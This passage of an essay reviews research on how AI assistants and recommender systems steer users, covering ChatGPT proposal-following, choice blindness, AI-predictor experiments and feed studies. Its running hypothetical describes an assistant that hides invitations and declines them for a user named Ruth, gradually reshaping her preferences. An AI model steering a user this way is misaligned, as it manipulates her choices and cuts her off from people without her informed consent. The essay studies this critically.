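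The researchers had GPT-4o label what happened after each of ChatGPT's replies in conversations with more than one turn. In 18.3% of turns the user followed a direction that ChatGPT had proposed, in 24.6% ChatGPT proposed a direction but the user didn't follow it, and in the other 57.1% ChatGPT proposed nothing. Users therefore followed about 43% of the proposals they received.

The paper also reports a rise from about 11% to almost 50% after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but it is unclear what these percentages count. The text describes them as the share of conversations in which the user followed at least one proposal, while the graph it cites plots the average percentage of turns for each participant. If a user accepted one proposal in a ten-turn conversation, the whole conversation would count under the first measure, but only one turn in ten would count under the second.

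The first reading fits the paper's other figures better. Over the whole period, 30.1% of conversations contained a proposal that the user followed, about midway between 11% and 50%. If users had been following proposals in almost half of all turns since May 2024, the overall figure of 18.3% would be surprisingly low.

More frequent proposals could produce much of a fourfold rise in such conversations, even if people had not become easier to lead. If a user has a 43% chance of accepting any one proposal, the chance that a conversation contains an accepted one rises from 43% with one proposal to about 81% with three. The same arithmetic weakens the paper's suggestion that following proposals leads to longer conversations, since a long conversation has more chances to contain an accepted proposal. Topics also changed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, with programming's share of conversations falling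 by about half and role-play nearly tripling. Users followed proposals most often when they treated ChatGPT as a companion.

Karnam and colleagues describe users who followed a proposal as successfully steered, but the data can't show what those users would have typed otherwise. Someone who gets a packing list for Rome and accepts an offer of a list of sights may have been about to ask for the sights anyway. They also count users who only gave information that ChatGPT had requested. A man who asks for help with his taxes and answers "Germany" when ChatGPT asks which country he lives in counts as steered, though he hasn't been diverted from anything. To find out how many people the proposals influenced, researchers would have to withhold some of them at random.

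The labels are also rough. On 50 conversations that the researchers checked by hand, GPT-4o's labels for this question were 75% accurate. GPT-4o labeled only 18.3% of turns as ones in which users followed a proposal, so a 25% error rate could distort that share substantially. For example, if GPT-4o was equally accurate on all three categories and split its mistakes evenly between the two wrong labels, the true share would be only about 9%. The real errors may follow another pattern, and the true share could even be higher than 18.3%. The donated histories show that ChatGPT often proposed a next step and that users often took it, but they don't provide an estimate of steering.

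### Defending a choice one did not make

If a suggestion does lead Ruth to decline, she may later explain the refusal as though it had been her own idea. Psychologists have deliberately produced this effect in experiments on *choice blindness*. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in three of the 15 rounds they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Those who missed one readily explained their "choice", and some praised details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

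In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), Johansson, Hall and colleagues had people choose between the same pairs of faces a second time. Participants were more likely to pick a face they had originally rejected if an unnoticed swap had made it look like their choice. They also rated those faces as more attractive when they saw them one at a time at the end. Believing they had chosen a face seems to have made them like it more.

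The effect can last beyond the session. In a 2018 study of political attitudes, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues secretly changed some of the participants' survey answers to the opposite position. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. When they answered the same questions a week later, their attitudes had still moved towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among people the researchers had asked to give arguments for those answers.

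That last finding may explain how a brief suggestion could have a longer effect. The participant in *Reactive Writers* who accepted a sentence and then explained why he agreed with it was also arguing for a position that someone else had supplied. Choice blindness is also a reason to treat the interviews with caution, since people who can explain choices they never made may not accurately report why they accepted a suggestion.

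These experiments are only partly comparable to using an assistant, because the participants were deceived about what they had chosen, whereas Ruth sees the draft and presses send. A closer match would be an assistant that declined invitations for her and later told her, "You usually turn down evening invitations". If she mistook those refusals for her own decisions and started explaining them, she might come to believe that she doesn't enjoy going out. However, nobody in these experiments was choosing how to spend an evening, and people probably have firmer views about their friends than about photographs of strangers.

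### Changed acts and changed preferences

The decisive evidence for a preference shift is what people choose or say once the suggestions have gone.

| Study | What people did at the time | What researchers found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Arnold and colleagues, captions | Used more of the words the keyboard predicted | No later measure |
| Arnold and colleagues, restaurant reviews | Wrote more praise | No clear change in star ratings |
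| Jakesch and colleagues | Argued the assistant's side about twice as often | A smaller shift in opinion in the same session |
| Karnam and colleagues | Followed a proposal in 18.3% of turns | No comparison without proposals |
| Johansson, Hall and colleagues, faces | Defended faces they had rejected | Chose those faces more often in a second round |
| Strandberg and colleagues, politics | Accepted about half of the altered answers | Attitudes still shifted after a week |

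The keyboard experiments show that suggestions changed people's behavior. The donated conversations don't show even that, because the users might have taken the same steps unprompted. Jakesch and colleagues, and later Williams-Ceci and colleagues, found changes in people's stated opinions, which is closer to a change in preferences. But an opinion about social media or the death penalty is different from a desire, such as wanting to go to dinner, and the 2023 survey came too soon after the writing to show whether the change lasted.

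Only the choice-blindness experiments found that people later preferred what they had at first rejected, and those experiments used deception and did not involve an AI assistant. Their results make it plausible that accepting a suggestion, and then explaining it to oneself, could change what a person wants. To find out whether an ordinary assistant has this effect, researchers would have to give some people drafts for a few weeks, take the drafts away, and see whether those people still turned down more dinner invitations than people who never had the drafts.

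## How people act when they know they have been predicted

Suppose Ruth's assistant shows one line under Tom's emailed invitation, "You will probably decline", and leaves her to write her own reply. Accepting and declining take about the same effort, and she already knew she could decline. If the line changes her answer, it does so because she knows she has been predicted. She might take the forecast as evidence about herself and go along with it, or she might resent it and accept the invitation to prove it wrong.

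### Two boxes and a predictor

People can respond to a prediction even when nobody tells them what it is. Aoi Naito and Hirokazu Shirado tested this on 1,305 people in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, using a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A participant can take two boxes, A and B, or only Box B. Box A always contains $1. The researchers tell her that an AI system has already predicted her choice. Box B contains $3 if the system predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. She doesn't learn the prediction until she has chosen, and her choice can't change what is in the box.

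| Participant's choice | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Taking both boxes pays a dollar more, whatever the AI predicted. But she may reason that if she takes only Box B, the AI will probably have foreseen it, and the box will be full. This is *evidential* reasoning, because she treats her choice as evidence of something already settled. In *causal* reasoning, she would consider only what her choice can bring about, and so would take both.

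In the first study, 41 of 100 people took only Box B when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random picker wheel decided what went into the box. The gap was larger in a second study of 601 people, where 45% and 42% took only Box B in two AI versions and 15.3% did in both random versions. In one of the AI versions, participants first talked to a chatbot that asked about their last expensive purchase, described their personality and then told them it knew what they would do. The chat made no detectable difference. Across the two studies, the AI label multiplied the odds of taking only Box B by 3.39 (95% interval 2.45 to 4.70), which would raise a share of 15% to about 38%.

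About 43% of participants gave up a guaranteed dollar, though they heard nothing about how reliable the predictor was. No AI had predicted anything, and the money in Box B didn't depend on any analysis of the participants.

Naito and Shirado explain this as a shift towards evidential reasoning. Their participants expected the AI to match their choice about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the random generator. But 62% is too low to justify taking only Box B, even for someone who reasons evidentially. If the AI is right with probability *p*, taking only Box B pays 3*p* on average and taking both pays 1 + 3(1 − *p*), so Box B alone is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. At 62%, Box B alone pays $1.86 and both boxes pay $2.14. Some participants will have been more confident than average, but those who took one box were not significantly more confident in the AI than those who took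 two.

The participants' own explanations suggest that the 43% includes both people who deferred to the predictor and people who tried to outwit it. One participant normally preferred the safe option but decided that, with an accurate AI, Box B was the only way to get the most money. Others rebelled. One of them, who thought the AI would expect caution, wrote, "I tried to do the opposite that the AI could predict". If the AI had predicted caution, Box B was empty and choosing it cost that participant a dollar.

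In a third study, 303 participants imagined facing the puzzle in everyday situations. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer you a job, and it makes offers only to candidates it predicts won't interview elsewhere. You then choose whether to turn down another firm's interview. Across three such stories, people chose the equivalent of taking only Box B 10.6% of the time when there was no predictor, 26.7% when the predictor was an AI and 36.6% when it was a human expert. Human predictors therefore influence choices too, and some participants said they would rather a person made such decisions.

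Some participants may also have misunderstood the story. One declined the second interview so as not to "jeopardize" the first company's offer, although that company had already decided. Declining is a reasonable precaution for someone who believes the decision is still open. This misunderstanding is less likely in the first two studies, where participants had to pass a comprehension check before choosing.

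### A prediction that became more accurate

In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted. It always predicted "only Box B" for half of them and "both boxes" for the other half. Overall accuracy rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last, although the predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado describe this pattern as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy.

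Nearly all of the rise came from the second group. There, the AI always predicted "both boxes", so Box B was always empty. Anyone who took it alone got nothing, while anyone who took both got a dollar. Getting nothing twice was reason enough to try the other option, regardless of what a participant thought about AI. In the first group, Box B always held $3, so people got $3 for taking it alone or $4 for taking both, and their choices hardly changed. Learning from payoffs would produce both results.

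The participants' beliefs also fit this explanation better. In the group with the empty box, people's estimates of the AI's accuracy rose by about one percentage point a round. If they were reasoning evidentially, their growing confidence in the AI should have made them more inclined to take only Box B, but they became less inclined to. A control group playing the same five rounds with an empty box and no predictor would have shown how much of the change came from payoffs alone. Naito and Shirado left out a random control because a random generator has no consistent expectation to convey, but a control in which the box stays empty wouldn't need to convey an expectation.

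The prediction helped make itself true because the software acted on it by leaving the box empty, and the empty box changed what people did. A bank's forecast of default works the same way when the bank responds by raising the interest rate. This kind of self-fulfilling forecast doesn't require anyone to defer to the AI's authority.

When a random generator filled Box B in the second study, about 85% of people took both boxes, so a forecast of "both boxes" would have been right about 85% of the time without any mention of a predictor. When people thought an AI was predicting them, the same forecast was right only about half the time in the first of five rounds and 69% of the time in the last. The comparison is rough, because the 85% comes from a single choice in a different study. But it suggests that mentioning an AI predictor first made the forecast less accurate, and that the empty boxes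 then moved people part of the way back towards taking both boxes. Someone who looked only at the five rounds would see a forecast fulfilling itself and miss the larger drop in accuracy that came before.

### Being told what one will do

None of those participants saw the prediction before choosing. In *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, apparently still a working paper, Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) told people the prediction first. They used the dictator game, in which one person receives money and decides how much to give to a stranger. Their software, trained on about 15,700 earlier decisions, used details such as a person's age, income and religion to predict whether they would give at most a quarter of the money, between a quarter and a half, or more than half.

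The 754 participants each had 200 points, worth £2. Before deciding how many to send Player B, some read a prediction such as "You will send Player B between 51 and 100 Points", and others read that they would get no prediction. A third group saw a prediction only if someone who regularly used AI tools had tried the software and approved it.

The software was right 62% of the time in testing. Predicting the middle range for everybody would have done better, because about 70% of the earlier decisions fell in that range. Participants heard only that the software was 85% more accurate than a random guess.

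People who saw the AI's forecast did not stray significantly further outside the predicted range than people who saw no forecast. But they gave less of the money, 31.5% instead of 35.8%, a difference of about 9p. Among the 460 people whose gifts fell within the range, those who saw the forecast gave about 83p and those who saw none gave about 94p. This second comparison is less reliable because seeing the forecast may have affected whose gifts fell within the range.

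A forecast with broad categories can change what people do without changing how often it comes true. If an assistant predicts that Ruth will decline an invitation, the prediction is correct whether she suggests another evening or just says no. If the prediction makes her replies curter, the assistant's accuracy will not change.

Gorny and colleagues had expected people to defy the predictions. In their model, people like to believe they act freely, and departing further from a forecast gives them stronger evidence that they do. Someone who would have given 90 points might give slightly more or less after hearing a forecast of 90. Like Naito and Shirado's evidential reasoners, these people treat their action as a sign of something they can't observe, but here doing so leads them away from the prediction.

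The model doesn't explain why people gave less instead of more. The forecast may have given them an excuse. Someone who was going to split the money evenly might read that she will send between 51 and 100 points and conclude that 70 is normal. But Gorny and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in what people thought others would give or what they considered appropriate.

Some people never saw a forecast because the human reviewer had rejected the software, and their behavior is harder to explain. They gave about 29% of the money, less than any other group, although they had no prediction to defy. Gorny and colleagues suggest that they were punishing unkindness, but the money they kept would have gone to a stranger, not the reviewer. Perhaps thinking about being predicted, or hearing that something had been withheld from them, was enough to make people less generous.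 Either would weaken the case that the content of the forecast changed how much people gave.

Some evidence suggests that personality matters. *Reactance*, a term introduced by the psychologist Jack Brehm in 1966, is the urge to act against a perceived threat to one's freedom. Among the 346 participants who scored above the median on a reactance questionnaire, Gorny and colleagues found that those who saw the AI's forecast gave amounts that averaged 3.6 percentage points further below the predicted range than those who did not see it. The other participants showed no significant effect. This pattern is consistent with the theory of reactance, but the analysis was exploratory, and participants filled in the questionnaire after the game, when the forecast might already have annoyed them.

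Defiance was plainer in an older experiment by Hannah and colleagues (1975), which Gorny and colleagues describe. The researchers gave people a personality test and then asked them to choose repeatedly between two card designs. Partway through, they falsely told people that the test had predicted their remaining choices with low, medium or high accuracy. People who were told medium or high chose against the predictions more often than people who were told low. Everyone got the same payment whatever they chose.

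### Forecasting one's own behaviour

Ruth's assistant could also ask her to predict what she will do. In 1980 Sherman reported asking people whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and 49% predicted that they would. When they were later asked to do it, 31% agreed, compared with 4% of people who had made no prediction. The forecasts were 45 percentage points too high as estimates of what people did unprompted, but only 18 points too high as estimates of what the forecasters themselves went on to do. Sherman called such errors "self-erasing" because making the prediction moved people's behavior toward it.

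This creates a problem for anyone who checks a forecast by asking people their plans and then watching what they do. Yamaguchi (山口), in *反応性の問題と予測妥当性の自己発生*, a Japanese reanalysis of Sherman's data, calls this problem the self-generation of predictive validity. If saying that you will vote makes you more likely to vote, a survey of voting intentions looks more accurate than it would if answering it had no effect.

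*The question-behaviour effect* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues, 2016) reports that among Sherman's participants, 40% of those who had predicted whether they would do something undesirable later said they had done it, compared with 68% of those who had made no prediction. Predicting seems to have moved people towards what they thought they ought to do.

Later research has found much smaller effects. Wood and colleagues calculated an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations, which falls to 0.15 after a correction for unpublished studies. Wilding and colleagues pooled 94 tests and found an average of 0.14, with smaller effects in the more carefully controlled tests. In a commentary on the paper by Wood and colleagues, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) point to their own estimate of 0.09 from randomised trials on health and cite two large trials, on bowel cancer screening and organ donation,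 that found no effect. If half of people would do something without being asked, an effect of 0.14 would raise the share to about 56%, a rise of about 6 points compared with Sherman's 27.

The effect may depend on how the question is worded. Wood and colleagues found an effect of 0.29 when researchers asked people to predict their behaviour. When researchers asked about intentions, the effect was only 0.12 and could have been due to chance. So "Do you think you'll go?" might influence Ruth more than "Do you intend to go?", although the two kinds of study also differed in other ways. Questions about risky or undesirable behaviour had no clear effect (−0.05), despite Sherman's result. The effect was 0.08 when surveys also asked people how much they would regret not acting, and 0.26 when they didn't. Wood and colleagues had suggested beforehand that questions about regret might look like blatant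 manipulation and provoke reactance.

### Following or defying

In theory, a public forecast can stay true whether people follow it or rebel, as long as their response varies smoothly with the forecast. But which way an assistant pushes someone depends on whether that person follows its prediction or rebels. These experiments differ in too many ways to settle that, so what follows is conjecture.

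I would put most weight on what the person gains.

In the five-round game, people moved towards the prediction when doing so earned them a dollar. In the dictator game, they moved in the direction that left them with more money, and mostly stayed inside the predicted range. In the card experiment, nothing was at stake, so people could enjoy proving the researchers wrong. Even those who gave up the dollar in Box A were often hoping for three. A forecast may mainly encourage people to do something they already had a reason to do. If Ruth is tired and half hoping for an excuse to decline, "You will probably decline" gives her that excuse.

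The effect of a prediction probably also depends on who makes it. People who predict their own behaviour tend to describe someone slightly better than themselves, and some then live up to the description. If Ruth is asked whether she will see an old friend, she may say yes and then feel bound to go. An assistant that learns from her record predicts that she will do what she did before. If she has refused such invitations all winter, it will predict another refusal, which may make her more likely to refuse.

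Ruth can ignore a forecast that she thinks is little better than a guess. If she thinks the assistant is usually right about her, she has more reason to treat its forecast as evidence, but also more reason to feel constrained by it. Whether she follows or resists the forecast might depend on how reactant she is and whether she reads it as advice. Participants in the dictator game were less inclined to see the prediction as advice when it came straight from the AI than when a person had approved the software. Gorny and colleagues think that the human endorsement may have led some of the less reactant participants to follow the prediction.

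If Ruth goes to dinner just to defy a prediction that she would decline, the prediction has still steered her. She can only defy a prediction she knows about, and she may see a drafted refusal as merely a convenience, since nothing in it shows that the assistant has predicted her choice. If so, adding the label "We predicted that you would decline" would make the assistant more honest, but the label could also influence her in a way that the unlabelled draft did not.

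## Feedback loops in recommender systems

Ruth can follow or defy a forecast about an invitation only if the invitation reaches her, and her assistant also decides whether each one goes to the top of her inbox or to a folder she seldom opens. A forecast can therefore influence her in a fourth way, by changing what she comes across. The assistant records what she does next and uses it in its next forecast, so a feedback loop can form even if she never sees a prediction or a draft. Recommender systems, which choose videos, posts and products for people, had such loops long before assistants did, and most of the research is about them.

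### Fewer dinners, same appetite

Suppose Ruth gets 25 evening invitations a year and always accepts 40% of those she sees. In the first year she sees them all and accepts ten. The assistant then starts showing her a share of the invitations equal to her recorded acceptance rate, and files the rest, which are just as appealing, in a folder. In the second year it shows her ten and she accepts four. If it counts the 15 she never opened as refusals, her recorded rate falls to 4 out of 25, or 16%. In the third year it shows her four, and she accepts one or two.

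The record is now biased because it puts her acceptance rate at 16%, although she still accepts 40% of the invitations she sees. A developer could correct that by counting only the invitations she opened. But she wouldn't see any more invitations, because at a rate of 40% the assistant would still show her only ten a year. Neither the biased record nor the hidden invitations mean that she has lost interest in dinners. To detect a preference shift, someone would have to show her all 25 invitations again and check whether she accepted fewer than ten.

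These effects can also occur separately. A draft refusal can bias the record without hiding anything. If Ruth does lose her taste for going out, the record may still describe her new taste accurately. The popular term "filter bubble" covers only the narrowing. According to *Recommendation with Generative Models* (2024), a survey of newer recommender systems, Pariser proposed in 2011 that social media feeds would limit people's exposure to differing viewpoints.

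### Growing alike without a change of taste

A biased record can change people's behaviour even if their tastes stay the same. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates communities of 100 people with fixed preferences. At each step, ten new items appear and each person picks one item they haven't used before. They know roughly how much they will like each item, but they also favour the top of the recommender's list. An item in tenth place has to be about six times as appealing as the one in first place to be chosen over it.

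A recommender system records only what people pick and can't observe how much they like it, so someone who picks a middling item because it was at the top of the list produces the same record as someone who loves it. After retraining, the system ranks that item higher for similar people, and some of them pick it too.

Chaney and colleagues measured how similar two people's choices were by dividing the number of items both had used by the number that at least one had used. If each has used ten items and they share five, the figure is 5/15, or one-third. People with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so the researchers compared each system with an ideal one that ranked items by their true value to each person. Systems trained only once made people's choices slightly too similar for a while, but the excess faded. Systems that kept retraining made choices more similar than the ideal system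 did, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in how much people liked what they chose. This happened with all four ordinary recommendation methods they tested, but not when the system recommended items at random. The people who lost most were generally those whose choices had become most like their neighbours'.

So a researcher who finds that users' choices have converged can't conclude that their tastes have converged too. Tests of new recommenders on this biased record also favour systems that resemble the one in use when the data were collected. Chaney and colleagues give the example of MovieLens, a film website whose data researchers often use. The site recommends films by comparing users' past behaviour, so methods that do the same will probably look better on its data than they are. A new version of Ruth's assistant would have a similar advantage if developers tested it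 on replies that the old version had drafted.

Chaney and colleagues advise developers to store what the system recommended alongside what the user did. In preliminary tests, they gave some records more weight than others to compensate for the influence of the recommendations. This made people's choices less alike and more valuable to them.

### When exposure is assumed to change taste

In other models, taste itself changes. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models each user's level of interest in each item. In its leading example, clicking on an item raises the user's interest in it, and seeing the item without clicking lowers that interest. The paper calls interests degenerate if they drift without limit from where they started.

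In a simple model, each time the system shows an item, the user's interest is multiplied by 1 + *k*. If *k* is 0.1, an interest of 1 grows to 2.6 after ten showings and to 117 after fifty. If *k* is −0.1, it falls to 0.35 after ten showings and keeps falling towards zero. A positive *k* describes a taste that grows with exposure, and a small negative one describes someone who gets bored. The runaway growth therefore comes from assuming that *k* is positive, and we can't work out from the mathematics which sign fits Ruth and dinner parties.

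Jiang and colleagues also prove that random variation doesn't prevent the drift. They assume that each showing raises interest when it is already high and lowers it when it is very low, on average by at least some fixed amount. They also assume that single changes are limited in size and that chance can always move a middling interest away from the middle. Under these conditions, interest will almost certainly drift to one extreme or the other if the system keeps showing the item.

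The recommender controls only how fast a user's interests become extreme. Jiang and colleagues simulated a system that showed a user five of 100 items at each step. A system that knew the user's current interests exactly drove them to extremes faster than two standard methods that had to learn them by trying different items. Showing items at random was slowest. The accurate system kept showing what the user already liked, and the resulting clicks made the user like it more.

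Chaney and colleagues, by contrast, simulated a system with access to everyone's tastes and used it as the harmless baseline for judging the others. Better knowledge of the user helps if tastes are fixed but can do harm if exposure reinforces them, so an assistant's developers would need to know which is true of their users before they could say whether a more accurate forecast was safer.

In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, adding a little noise to the accurate system sped up the drift, because the system happened to recommend items whose appeal grew faster. Only a lot of noise slowed it. The best remedies they found were to keep recommending some items at random and to keep adding new ones at a steady rate, so that the system never had to show any item indefinitely. They acknowledge that nobody can observe a user's interests directly, so studying this drift in real people requires a good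 way of measuring interest.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, also assume that people come to like what they already lean towards. They represent a person's taste as an arrow and each item as another arrow of the same length. The smaller the angle between the two, the more the person likes the item, and their measure of liking, called affinity, is the cosine of that angle. If *p* is the taste and *q* the recommended item, the new taste points in the direction of

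*p* + η(*p* · *q*)*q*

where *p* · *q* is the affinity and η sets how impressionable the person is. A liked item pulls the taste towards itself and a disliked one pushes it away.

Each showing of a liked item divides the tangent of the angle between the person's taste and the item by 1 + η. Suppose the angle starts at 60°, which gives an affinity of 0.5, and η is 0.2. After five showings the angle is 35° and the affinity 0.82. After ten, the angle is 16° and the affinity 0.96. A recommender can therefore score well with hardly any skill by finding something a person mildly likes and showing it repeatedly. If many people start with different tastes near the same item, their tastes all converge on that item. Dean and Morgenstern call this *mode collapse* and distinguish it from polarization, in which a population moves to two opposite poles.

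Dean and Morgenstern then design a recommender that leaves tastes roughly where they were. Mixing items on different sides of a person's taste can do this because their pulls cancel, whereas always showing the closest available item slowly pulls the taste towards that item. For example, if a taste lies midway between two items, each 30° away, showing each at random, equally often, will keep the taste roughly steady, provided the person becomes less impressionable over time. But if both items are more than 45° away, a chance run of one item moves the taste towards it, and the person ends up disliking the other. The method therefore requires a sufficiently varied stock of items. It also requires knowing the person's original taste, which the recommender has to learn by showing things that may change it. They give conditions under which the recommender can still infer the original taste from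 the person's reactions.

Both models assume that exposure changes what people like, so neither is evidence that it does. Dean and Morgenstern mention research suggesting that people soon tire of very similar recommendations, which would work in the opposite direction. Researchers have to study people to find out which effect is stronger.

### Ratings that follow the prediction

*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius and colleagues, 2013) describes three laboratory experiments that tested whether a predicted rating influences the rating a person then gives. Adomavicius and colleagues had already reported the figures below in 2011.

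In the first experiment, 206 people watched an episode of a television comedy they hadn't seen. Some read beforehand that a recommender system predicted they would rate it 4.5 out of 5, and others that it predicted 1.5. The researchers had made up both numbers. On average, people who saw the high number rated the episode 3.48, those who saw the low one rated it 2.78, and those who saw no prediction rated it 3.22. When the researchers described the system as still in early development, the averages for the high and low predictions were 3.08 and 2.83, a difference that could be due to chance. People evidently took the prediction as information and gave it less weight when they trusted the source less.

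The second experiment used real predictions, based on how each of 197 people had rated other programmes. The researchers showed some people the true prediction and others a prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 stars. Ratings were about half a star higher after a raised prediction than after a lowered one, but seeing the true prediction made no difference. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and each star that the researchers added to or removed from the prediction moved the ratings by about 0.35 of a star.

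It's less clear that anyone's preferences changed. In the first experiment, the made-up number had about the same effect when people saw it after the episode (3.43 against 2.88), and by then it could no longer affect how much they had enjoyed watching. It probably influenced how they turned their experience into a rating. People also gave their ratings in the same session, so nobody knows whether they would have rated the episode differently a week later. These experiments are therefore better evidence that predictions bias ratings than that they change preferences.

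The bias may also correct itself. Suppose a system wrongly predicts that someone will give four stars to a type of comedy she would rate at three, and 35% of the error carries over into her rating. She gives 3.35. If the system retrains and predicts 3.35 for the next one, she gives about 3.12, and the error keeps shrinking. An accurate prediction has no effect here, so the influence only delays the correction. In the earlier example where retraining doubled the share of users who declined, even an accurate forecast raised refusals. Self-correction in the comedy example assumes that a system's own mistakes carry over as the altered predictions did, and that the share carried over stays the same. Adomavicius and colleagues ask how far repeated biased predictions could pull people, which their single sessions couldn't show.

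### Experiments on feeds

Recent experiments on political content are much larger, and some lasted weeks or months. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built an imitation of YouTube with real videos and real recommendations. Across four experiments, 8,883 Americans watched videos about gun control or the minimum wage for about 23 minutes on average.

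In the first three experiments, people watched an opening video and then chose up to four more from lists of four. One group got slanted lists, in which three videos took the same side as the one they had just watched and one took the other side. The other group got balanced lists, with two videos from each side. Conservatives with slanted lists chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than conservatives with balanced lists, and liberals with slanted lists chose liberal videos 6 points more often than liberals with balanced lists. People choosing at random would have shifted by about 12 points, so the difference between the lists is enough to explain these results.

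Liu and colleagues measured political attitudes on a scale from 0 to 1 and mostly found no shifts, although they could reliably detect ones as small as 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the experiment. The exceptions, both in the third experiment, were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. The choice of opening video did affect moderates, so participants' views could be changed. In the fourth experiment, making some people watch steadily more extreme videos had no substantial effect on their attitudes. On YouTube itself, Liu and colleagues found that extreme videos about these topics led to slightly more moderate recommendations.

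Twenty-three minutes is too short to rule out an effect that takes years. The recommendations also came from a fixed set, so the system wasn't learning from its users. Liu and colleagues mention a longer experiment by Haroon and colleagues, who got more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users to watch more balanced news and found no detectable change in attitudes.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found that X's algorithm can change users' political attitudes. In a seven-week experiment in the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users to either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Among these, people who switched to the algorithmic feed moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative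 direction on questions about policy and current events, compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Among people who had started on the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one had no detectable effect on political attitudes. Neither switch changed party loyalties or feelings about the other party.

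The accounts that people follow may explain why turning the algorithm off didn't reverse its effect. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative political activists, which changed what they would see even without the algorithm. If they had gone back to a chronological feed at the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Similarly, if Ruth's assistant stopped filtering her mail after Tom had given up inviting her, she still wouldn't get invitations from him.

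The shift has other possible explanations. Most users had the algorithmic feed by default, so those on the chronological feed had chosen it and may respond differently to what they read. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but not for personality. The algorithm also showed more conservative content to both Democrats and Republicans. A loop that only amplified each person's existing taste would push the two groups apart, so the shift may be due more to this common slant than to predictions of what each user wanted. Most of the shift seems to have occurred among Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved. That partly fits Dean and Morgenstern's assumption that people move towards content they already like, but gives no sign that people move away from content they dislike. The sample was too small to be sure of either.

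In an earlier study during the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta replaced users' algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones and found no political effects. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that those users, too, had already chosen whom to follow under the algorithm's influence.

Changing which posts an algorithm favours can also affect how users feel about political opponents. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes an experiment on 1,256 American users of X. Moving posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democracy up or down in users' feeds changed how hostile they felt towards the other party. An expert comment published by Science Media Centre Spain cautions that the researchers measured only short-term effects, at the height of the 2024 election campaign.

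The Prosocial Ranking Challenge ran on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months during the same election year. Its organisers randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternative rankings. Stafford's *Another algorithm is possible* describes one ranking that added news from ideologically diverse sources and another that replaced political content with posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats. On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between the parties by 0.03 standard deviations, a quarter the size of the shift in policy views on X.

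In these experiments, recommendations consistently changed what people watched or followed. The effects on attitudes ranged from undetectable to about a tenth of a standard deviation, far less than the runaway drift in the models. But findings about politics may not apply to Ruth's evenings, because people hear about politics from many other sources and often have firm views on it. None of these experiments compared a system that retrained on behaviour it had influenced with one that didn't, so they test the effect of exposure but not the whole feedback loop.

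### From a feed to an assistant

A feed shows Ruth dozens of posts, but her assistant shows her one draft. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, people could still choose something further down the list if they liked it much more. If the assistant drafts a refusal, Ruth has to come up with any other answer herself. Her response to the draft is also less informative. A feed can log that she passed over nine posts and opened the tenth, whereas the assistant learns only whether she sent, changed or deleted the draft.

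That makes random exploration, one of the remedies from the models, both more useful and riskier. If a film website recommends a documentary at random, an uninterested user loses a second or two. An assistant that accepted random invitations to see how Ruth felt about them would cause far more trouble. The assistant could explore more safely by varying the drafts she reviews, or by sometimes not giving her a draft.

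An assistant that acts on its predictions also changes how other people treat its user. Someone on X can unfollow an account in a moment, but if an assistant has declined three of Tom's invitations to Ruth, she can't change a setting to make him send a fourth. The other remedy, a steady supply of new items, is hard to apply for the same reason. A video site gets new videos whatever one viewer does, while the invitations Ruth receives depend partly on how she answered earlier ones.

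The assistant's wider access to Ruth's life could help it learn what she wants. A video site mostly records what people do on the site, where they are choosing among its own recommendations. Ruth's assistant might see that she booked a concert on her own or arranged a dinner by text message. It had no part in those choices, so they are better evidence of what she wants than replies it drafted. But wider access also spreads mistakes. If the assistant wrongly concludes that she avoids evenings out, it may apply that to her travel plans and restaurant bookings as well as her invitations.

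Evidence about feedback loops that run through an assistant's memory is still limited. *Remembered as Brief* found that a stored preference for short answers led one model to make more decisions on the user's behalf. The experiment tested only how the memory affected the answer, not whether the user's response would then strengthen the memory. *Recommendation with Generative Models* suggests that generative systems could worsen filter bubbles or offer new ways to counter them.

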